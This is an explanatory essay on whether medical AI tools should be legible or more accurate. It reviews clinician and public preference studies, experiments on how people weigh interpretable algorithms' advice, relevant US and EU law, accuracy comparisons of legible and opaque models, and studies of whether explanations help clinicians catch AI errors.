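Clinicians say they want explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants thought it important to know how much each feature contributed to a model's output. More participants strongly agreed on the importance of knowing how uncertain the model was than on any other item, although the difference could be chance. They cared significantly less about the mathematics. Radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of lung cancer staging, were more willing to adopt AI with explanations than black-box AI.

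Answers like these don't tell us how much accuracy anyone would give up. Most people offered an explanation on top of a prediction will take it. A discrete choice experiment gets closer, because it makes people trade one feature against another. Each respondent chooses several times between imaginary tools that differ in, say, accuracy, speed and price, and researchers estimate from the choices how much value people attach to each level of each feature. They then usually calculate:

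importance of a feature = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) / (the sum of these gaps over all features)

The result depends heavily on the range the researchers chose for each attribute. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese experiment in which diagnosis took between 0 and 30 minutes while accuracy ran from 60% to 100%. Those ranges made speed likely to look unimportant next to accuracy.

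von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, had 114 German radiologists choose ten times between two AI tools, with the option of taking neither. The tools differed in provider, application, quality, time saved and price. The radiologists cared more about saving time than about a tool that finds anomalies they would miss themselves. Explainability wasn't among the five features, nor among the seven that the researchers had started with after studying the market and interviewing five radiologists. The researchers had also considered including tools that performed worse than a radiologist. They gave up on the idea because the radiologists who tried out the survey avoided any such tool, whatever else it offered.

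Zhang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of this kind, covering 30 uses of AI in health care. Effectiveness, which mostly means accuracy, was the most important feature for 17 of the 30. In their breakdown, three of the studies with clinicians included explainability as a feature, and effectiveness came first in all three. These studies surveyed 91 US primary care providers, 66 US radiologists and 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals. The Australians, who traded features against time, put the highest value, 111 minutes, on keeping accuracy from falling below its current level.

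Not all clinicians put accuracy first. In a study of 362 clinicians in Ghana, how they interacted with the tool mattered most and its effectiveness mattered least. A group of Dutch trauma surgeons cared most about how the tool presented information. Across the review, usability mattered more in decision support than in diagnosis. But explainability did not rank first in any of the clinician studies, so they provide little evidence that clinicians would knowingly accept a less accurate tool because they could understand it.

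### What patients and the public say

Researchers have run fewer of these experiments with patients. Zhang and colleagues found five, and only one included explainability. The 396 Chinese patients in it put effectiveness first and explainability last. Kostick-Quenet (2023) interviewed 40 patients and physicians about a calculator that predicts survival after surgery to implant a heart pump. Their trust depended more on the calculator's accuracy, its validation and the data behind it than on how its algorithm worked.

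Members of the public give more mixed answers. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between AI systems that might diagnose or treat them. Whether a physician had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total importance in their choices, explainability for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8%, and performance for only 6.6%. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore and found a similar order, with 31.5% for responsibility and 27.7% for explainability.

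By these figures, the public gives explanations about four times as much weight as accuracy. However, the Danish survey described every system as at least as good as a physician, and the best as "significantly better", without giving numbers. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

A British study did include a worse system. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public. Each jury met for five days and heard from expert witnesses. On the third and fourth days, the jurors discussed four situations and voted on which of three automated systems an organisation should use in each.

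| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For the two medical decisions, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system even though it came with no explanation. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came out. A juror recalled evidence that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Jurors valued explanations because they could help people learn from a decision and spot bias in the system. Explanations counted for more in recruitment, perhaps because a rejected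 job applicant can act on the reasons.

The option missing from the Danish survey doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Hardly any British juror wanted the least accurate system for a medical decision, so nearly all of them chose between the other two. The Danish survey also assigned a value to each feature of those two systems. A system that is only as good as a physician and harder to explain than a physician's decision scores −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. One that is significantly better but has no explanation scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. These scores are nearly equal, whereas the British jurors preferred the more accurate system by 31 to 5 and 33 to 2.

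The expert witnesses and the discussions may have changed the jurors' minds. The jurors also considered specific cases, a stroke and a donor kidney, where the harm from an error is easy to picture, while the Danes were thinking about AI in hospitals in general. The Danish survey also included an option the juries lacked, a system as good as a physician and just as explainable, so respondents could get a full explanation without dropping below a physician's accuracy. That option scored 0.787, well above either of the others.

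Other studies mostly found the same preference as the juries. In seven studies with 2,475 people, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that people value interpretability, particularly when the stakes are high or resources are scarce, but put accuracy first (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*). Seven of the public studies in Zhang and colleagues' review included explainability. Effectiveness came first in four of them, and responsibility came first in the Danish and Singaporean surveys. Explainability came first only in a South African study that hadn't included effectiveness as a feature.

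### What people do with a tool they understand

Choosing a legible tool is different from following its advice, and people who can see how a tool works sometimes follow it less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

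For half of the decisions, the allocators got a recommendation from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. The allocators accepted more recommendations from the machine learning model. When the formula and the model performed about equally well, overruling the formula led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

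The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, and proposed two reasons. The first is what they call "overconfident troubleshooting". When the formula recommended something surprising, allocators made up a story about how the sales figures had led to it, then used that story to justify overruling it. They thought they understood the causes better than they did. They couldn't do this with the machine learning model because they couldn't see how it reached its recommendations. The second reason is that the allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, and relied on their judgement.

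This makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from legibility. An allocator might reasonably have trusted the machine learning model more because it took next week's promotion into account, or because a colleague had vouched for it. To isolate the effect of legibility, researchers would have to keep the advice the same and change only what people know about how the tool works.

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, did this with 509 online participants. Each looked at ten periods of past demand for a product and forecast the next one, then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. They did this for ten products and earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

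weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, so someone who starts at 800, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has a weight of 0.5. All participants saw the same ten algorithmic forecasts. One group learned nothing about their source. A second learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods, and a third learned that it was a neural network and saw how to reproduce its calculations. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had built two algorithms that gave the same answers.

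| What participants learned | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast (units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111.2 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135.0 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 106.8 |

The people who understood the algorithm best used it least, and their forecasts were the worst. Everyone would have done better by copying the algorithm, whose average error was 66.2. The difference in error between the neural network group and the group that learned nothing could be due to chance.

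Haubitz and colleagues think that people expect an algorithm to be sophisticated and are disappointed when it only takes an average. Consistent with this, participants followed the algorithm less the more they thought it was too simple for the task, while thinking it too complex made no significant difference. But the simple average was the best possible method, because the researchers had generated demand that varied randomly around a fixed level. Participants had no private information that could justify departing from it. A doctor who discounts a five-item risk card may know something about the patient that isn't on the card, so giving advice little weight isn't always a mistake.

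In earlier work by the same team, 94.9% of 450 business students said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. When the students then had to decide which spare parts to stock, those who got an explanation of a simple algorithm followed its advice less than those who didn't, although the advice was optimal. These results are consistent, because a person may want to know how a tool works in order to decide when to ignore it, though these students judged this poorly.

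None of these experiments let people choose between a legible tool and a more accurate one, but they suggest that choosing the legible tool could reduce accuracy in two ways. A hospital that picks a simple score over a better model might lose some accuracy because the score is weaker, and more because its doctors have a low opinion of it.

### Are the reasons for wanting legibility good ones?

The pneumonia project is good evidence that people can find and repair faults in a legible model. But experts found the faults by reviewing the whole model, and even they missed two. As with the X-ray model from Mount Sinai, a doctor looking at one patient would find such a fault harder to spot. In that patient's explanation, the asthma rule might be a small negative number among dozens of others.

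Doctors also have to explain decisions to patients. The Danish survey suggests that people care about this, but Ploug and colleagues note that patients might instead be able to trust a professional who understands the system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, includes the views that patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it and that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable.

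A doctor can answer "How do you know I'm at high risk?" reasonably well without explaining how the model works, such as by telling the patient how often it has been right about similar patients. A good answer to "What could I do to lower my risk?" does require knowing how the model works. A legible score at least shows which factors count, but a factor can predict an outcome without causing it. Asthma, for example, can predict lower risk among pneumonia patients, but they shouldn't be told that it protects them.

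The role of liability is harder to assess. Cancer researchers and clinicians interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* raised liability for harm from algorithmic errors when discussing explainability, though some saw it as a future problem because few such tools were in clinical use. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from November 2026, still describes responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses as not fully resolved. In principle, legibility could help or hurt a doctor. A doctor who followed a readable score can point to their reasons, but if the score contained an obvious error, a patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor didn't notice it. A doctor who followed an opaque model would have to defend relying on it at all. Until courts have decided more cases, doctors can only guess whether a legible tool is legally safer.

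Overseers also prefer legible tools because they want to protect their professional standing, though they are less likely to give this reason in a survey. Participants in the precision oncology study expected conflicts between physicians and algorithms, and one thought it would be very hard to convince a physician of a surprising prediction from a black box. A legible tool lets the physician dispute its output and remain the expert. This is useful when the physician is right, but at Tapestry, being able to dispute the formula led staff to overrule it when they shouldn't have. Concern for status can also make overseers reject a legible tool, since an experienced doctor may feel they can't learn anything from a five-item card. Two of the oncology participants thought that explainability was overrated and that algorithms couldn't have it without performing worse.

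Staff accepted Tapestry's machine learning model even though it wasn't legible, partly because colleagues they respected were involved. Hospitals could likewise have senior clinicians help test a model. But this would give staff a good reason to trust the model only if the clinicians had checked its results and not merely endorsed it.

### What the law requires

The law sometimes gives developers a reason to make a tool legible, whatever clinicians prefer. US lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, as van der Veer and colleagues note. For medical software, the main US provision is in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify for this exclusion, the software must, among other things, let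 clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

The card for kidney risk could plausibly meet this condition, because a doctor can check every item against the patient's record. The neural network that shows only 0.81 would be unlikely to. The network would still be legal, but its developer would have to follow the rules for medical devices, which can mean more testing, more paperwork and a longer wait. That gives a small company a commercial reason to build the card even if the network is more accurate. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however legible it is, so the condition gives developers of radiology AI no such incentive. The FDA has revised its guidance on decision support more than once, so developers have to check how it currently interprets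 the condition.

European data protection law instead gives rights to the person affected. Ploug and colleagues cite Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation, under which people subject to profiling have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They point out that this wording is vague. It could require a hospital to do anything from saying that a computer's recommendation played a part in the decision to making every significant step reproducible, which would rule out some of the best-performing systems.

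The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the developers of high-risk systems. These systems include AI in many medical devices. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

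As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable they would apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to a year more.

Neither article requires a doctor to be able to follow how a model reached its output. A developer could try to comply with an opaque network by publishing its error rates for different groups of patients, warning about the cases it handles badly, and making its output easy to reject. Regulators may ask for more once they start enforcing the duties. But the text is mostly about whether people can use a system properly and overrule it, and a readable model is only one way to help them do so.

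## How much accuracy does a legible tool give up?

The kidney card's AUC of 0.75 and the network's 0.85 were hypothetical. In real comparisons, the gap ranges from zero to roughly 0.10, depending on the kind of data and on which legible and opaque tools are compared.

### Why expect a gap?

The card adds one point for a recent dose of a kidney-damaging drug, whoever the patient is. Suppose the drug hardly affects people with healthy kidneys but is very dangerous to anyone whose creatinine is already raised. The right number of points for the drug then depends on the creatinine result, which statisticians call an interaction. The card's designers could add a line for that pair, but they would soon run out of space if they did the same for other pairs. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data have 46 characteristics per patient, which makes 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three.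 A neural network can use any of these combinations, but there are too many for a person to read.

With unlimited data, a flexible model should never do worse than a simple one, since it could always learn the simple rule. But hospitals have limited data, and a flexible model may overfit by learning chance patterns that won't recur in the next patients. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that clinical tables tend to suit simple models. The samples are often small and full of errors and gaps. They usually have only a few predictors, most with a fairly straightforward relationship to the outcome.

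In one study, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, could need more than 20 times as many events (such as deaths) per predictor as logistic regression before its performance was stable. If logistic regression needed 10 deaths per predictor, a model with 20 predictors would need 200 deaths in its data, and a random forest might need more than 4,000.

### Adding up curves

Legible models have also improved since the 1990s. With logistic regression's fixed weights, ten extra years of age add the same amount at 30 as at 80. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes a heat map for each of a few selected pairs of characteristics:

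log odds of the outcome = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each f is a curve or heat map, and the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the patient's risk. To get a prediction, you look up the patient's values on each graph and add the results.

In the pneumonia model, the baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Age contributes about −0.27 up to age 50, rising to +0.35 by 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If an 86-year-old has that fever and everything else contributes zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, the risk is 19%, and a doctor can see that age accounts for the whole difference.

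The heat maps show how the effect of one factor depends on another, which separate curves can't. For example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

They compared these models with logistic regression and with two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The tasks were to predict deaths from pneumonia and to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

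| Model | Legible? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best legible model scored highest on pneumonia and nearly matched the top score on readmission. The table doesn't include the neural network that the 1990s researchers rejected as too risky, but that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

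Adding pairwise interactions raised the pneumonia AUC by only 0.003. Most of the additive model's gain came from its curves. Medical experts had cut age and other measurements into bands for the logistic regression, and when the team gave the additive model the same bands, it lost about 0.01 of its 0.014 lead.

The readmission model is less clearly legible. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which an expert could review in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,400. Caruana and colleagues point out that usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, and the software can sort those by their effect on the predicted risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the four with the largest effect all counted earlier hospital stays, which a doctor can easily check. But experts found the asthma fault by reviewing a whole model, and anyone is unlikely to do that with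 more than 4,400 graphs.

Even a single graph can be hard to use. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps in current additive models are often so jagged that experts can't compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only 15 graphs, each a single smooth hill or valley over two characteristics. On a diabetes dataset, it performed almost as well as a standard additive model with pairwise terms (AUC 0.824 against 0.831). Plain logistic regression scored 0.825, so extra complexity helped little on this dataset.

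The loss of accuracy was much larger on a dataset of bicycle hire, where the typical error was 66 bikes, against 49 for the standard model with pairs. Without pairs, the standard model's error was 100, because bicycle hire has strong interactions between variables. For example, the morning rush presumably matters on working days but not on Sundays.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin thinks a legible model is often as accurate as an opaque one, at least for data in tables where each column means something to an expert. One of her reasons is that people who can read a model notice problems in the data and fix them before building the next version. Caruana and colleagues found such a problem when their pneumonia model's graph for heart rate looked odd. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had entered both normal and unmeasured rates as zero.

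Her other reason is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) supports the premise, noting that additive models with similar accuracy can produce very different curves. This variation also weakens the case for reading such models. If two equally accurate models show different effects of age, a doctor who studies one of them learns how that model uses age, but not necessarily how age affects patients.

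Rudin and Joanna Radin have suggested that a legible model might always be possible and that "we just have not been trying". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) explains that Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only where nobody can build a legible model that matches them.

Recent tests on tabular data mostly show small gaps. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on a collection of small datasets. TabPFN, an opaque model pretrained on artificial tables, came first with an average rank of 1.63. A current version of Caruana's additive model came second with 2.26, ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque method, with 3.30. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and Caruana is a co-author of the paper. The additive model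 also had help from TabPFN, which the team used to choose which interactions to include. A hospital could do the same, using an opaque model in development and giving its doctors a legible one.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 legible methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They didn't include opaque models, so they couldn't measure the trade-off between legibility and accuracy, but they cite work by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against it. For yes-or-no predictions, the most common kind in medicine, they found no stable ranking among the legible methods. A developer who gives up on legible methods because one did worse than a neural network may therefore have picked the wrong one. Methods that search for the simplest possible model also took much longer to train.

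In medicine, researchers have mostly compared machine learning with logistic regression. Hu and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis in which machine learning had no advantage in AUC across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Newer results look similar. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, from October 2025, reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87). The machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 but a wider range (0.65 to 0.98), probably because many teams had fitted them to small samples. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a May 2026 study of people taking HIV drugs, logistic regression performed slightly better.

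These comparisons only partly answer the question about legibility. Caruana's additive models are a form of machine learning that people can read, while a logistic regression with hundreds of inputs is hard to follow. The AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks match the real ones, and 79% of the studies in the 2019 analysis didn't report this.

### Where the gap is real

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse. A nurse can work out the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by hand, adding points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and alertness. NHS England now requires an updated version, NEWS2, in ambulances and acute hospitals, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*.

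*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compares NEWS with competing scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. In 16,693 of them, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care. The table shows the results at high-risk thresholds that the team set to give each score about the same specificity.

| Score | Type | AUC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught |
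| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eCART | Proprietary AI | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 |
| MEWS (an older score) | Points | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 |

eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer patients. At a lower threshold the two caught almost the same number, but eCART flagged 36% fewer patients, which matters to staff who already dismiss most of their alerts. An older review by Linnen and colleagues, summarised in *MultiCardioNet*, found a similar difference across six studies. Staff had to assess 4.9 patients for each real case with statistical or machine learning scores, and 7.1 with points scores.

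But the other two proprietary scores did no better than NEWS. The Epic index did worse, although Edelson and colleagues describe it as the most widely available proprietary score. A hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index would have lost accuracy as well as legibility. Several of the researchers, including Edelson and Churpek, developed eCART, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

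Legibility may not explain NEWS's deficit, either. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested eCART on 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals in three health systems and found an AUC of 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS. eCART uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results and recent trends. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, but a legible model could include all of them. An earlier eCART based on logistic regression scored 0.775, only slightly above NEWS, which suggests that the newer method helped as well as the extra data. Separating the two effects would require fitting an additive model to the same 97 inputs, which neither study did. Part of the gap comes from keeping the score simple enough for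 nurses to add up by hand, which is no longer necessary in a hospital with electronic records.

Some researchers argue that better prediction of death within 24 hours would add little clinical value, and that hospitals should work on ease of use instead, according to *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (2025). The paper also cites an evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. Still, there is plenty of room to reduce false alarms. At the usual threshold, staff have to assess 8.2 patients for each one who has a cardiac arrest, needs emergency intensive care or dies within a day, according to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*.

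The accuracy gap is clearest for medical images. A tumour is a pattern across thousands of pixels, so nearly all the information about whether a patient has cancer lies in interactions between pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that additive models lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate. Grote notes that the studies in which AI first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep neural networks, and doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace them.

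Researchers have tried to make the networks themselves easier to follow. BagNets scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. It came close to the best networks of its time on everyday photographs. A team including Rudin built a network for mammograms that compares the edge of a lump with examples it has learned. The network's AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote considers it unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, and therefore whether the design reduced its accuracy. These models are only partly legible, because a doctor can see which example the network matched but not everything that went into the match.

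### What the missed cases are worth

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will develop a serious complication, and enough staff to follow up 1,000. Each of two tools flags 1,000 patients. The legible one finds 300 of the 500 cases and the opaque one finds 375, so the hospital would miss 75 more cases by using the legible tool.

That price assumes that both tools work as well in use as they did in testing. Now suppose both have learned something like the asthma pattern, which testing on old records can't reveal, and that it would cost C cases in use. If the hospital's experts read the legible model, they have a probability q of finding the fault and repairing it. On average:

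opaque tool: 375 − C cases found

legible tool: 300 − (1 − q) × C cases found

The legible tool is the better choice if q × C is greater than 75. If the experts have an even chance of finding the fault, C has to be more than 150 cases. If nobody reads the model, q is zero and the hospital gives up 75 cases without any benefit. If testing the opaque tool from outside exposes a fault, that fault is no longer a reason to prefer the legible tool.

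### A "lethal prejudice"?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should not give up accuracy for a legible tool without good evidence of benefits that make up for the loss. Without that evidence, he wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it.

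Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy helps patients only through what clinicians do with the output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. They say this is more likely when people can't understand the algorithm. If clinicians won't use an opaque tool, its extra accuracy doesn't help patients, so designers have a reason to build a legible one even if the clinicians are unreasonable to refuse it. Accuracy also matters less for some jobs. One pathologist in a study they cite was content for software to point out suspicious areas without being very accurate, since a pathologist would look at them anyway.

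In the example, the legible tool correctly warns about 300 patients and the opaque tool about 375. If doctors act on 80% of the legible tool's correct warnings and 60% of the opaque tool's, they help 240 patients with the legible tool and 225 with the opaque one, so the less accurate tool is better. The opaque tool is better only if doctors act on its correct warnings more than 80% as often as they act on the legible tool's (300/375).

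However, opacity may not make people less willing to follow advice. Tapestry's staff followed the opaque model more often than the simple formula, and participants in Haubitz and colleagues' study did the same when they believed the forecasts came from a neural network. If doctors behave like that, the opaque tool's accuracy advantage would grow in practice, but they might also follow it more often when it is wrong.

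Grote objects to London's comparison with drugs because a drug that works in a trial will usually work in the next hospital, while a model may not. In Thailand, for example, a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Grote expects legible models to be more stable from place to place, and would accept somewhat lower accuracy in return. Churpek and colleagues' results don't support this expectation for early warning scores. Across their three hospital systems, the two tools' AUCs varied by about the same amount, from 0.807 to 0.872 for eCART and from 0.744 to 0.808 for NEWS.

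The two sides disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London condemns a blanket preference for simple models, and Hatherley and colleagues condemn one for accurate models. They differ mainly on who has to prove their case, which matters less once a hospital has the relevant facts.

Before buying an opaque tool, a hospital can use its own records to compare the tool's accuracy with that of the best legible model anyone can build from the same inputs. For data in tables the difference will often be small, and then London's argument has little force. For images it will probably be large. The hospital can't learn from its records how often clinicians would act on each tool's correct and incorrect warnings, or how many serious faults experts would find by reading a model but miss by testing it. To learn that, researchers would have to assign some wards to each kind of tool and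 compare patient outcomes.

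## Do explanations help people catch a tool's mistakes?

A doctor on the ward usually sees one recommendation from a tool and perhaps a short explanation. The hope is that the explanation will seem sensible when the recommendation is good and strange when it is bad, so the doctor will accept or reject it correctly.

If that's right, explanations should make doctors more accurate both when the tool is right and when it is wrong. But explanations might instead make them follow the tool more often. Accuracy would then rise when the tool is right and fall when it is wrong, because explanations would increase over-reliance (following a tool's advice when it is wrong).

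### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

Suppose a tool is right about 80 patients out of 100. Without explanations, doctors reach the correct diagnosis for 70 of those 80 and for 10 of the other 20. With explanations, they get 76 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Their total rises from 80 to 82, so a study that reported only the total would conclude that explanations help. But the doctors now avoid only 6 of the tool's 20 mistakes instead of 10. If r is the share of cases in which the tool is right:

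change in overall accuracy = r × (change when the tool is right) + (1 − r) × (change when the tool is wrong)

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model gave an answer for each photograph, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some people saw only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same people's accuracy without the AI.

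| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation led to the best results overall, but it also hurt people's results the most when the AI was wrong. It was best overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same, people would do better without the written explanation once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

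Some studies can't test whether explanations help people catch a tool's mistakes because participants never see wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct.

The clinician's initial diagnosis also matters. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, sorted 1,508 melanoma decisions by 109 clinicians into eight groups, based on whether the clinician was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the clinician switched. When the AI was right, its advice and explanations raised the number of correct diagnoses from 853 to 994 out of 1,212. When the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell from 146 to 101 out of 296. In 64 of those 146 cases, the clinician gave up a correct diagnosis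 for the AI's wrong one.

The 15 most accurate clinicians made more mistakes with the AI (38) than without it (26). Part of that increase may be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked these clinicians for their high scores without the AI. These figures also compare explained advice with no advice, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the explanations.

### Heat maps and biased models

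The best-known experiment on that question is reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

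Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*. An ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023) reports that explanations didn't reduce the harm.

The fault was visible in the explanations. Michigan Engineering describes one that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, although bone density has nothing to do with why someone can't breathe. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice the highlighted area, wonder why a model for heart and lung disease was using it, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. A heat map helps only with the first step. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to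 spot a pattern that hospital staff might notice over months.

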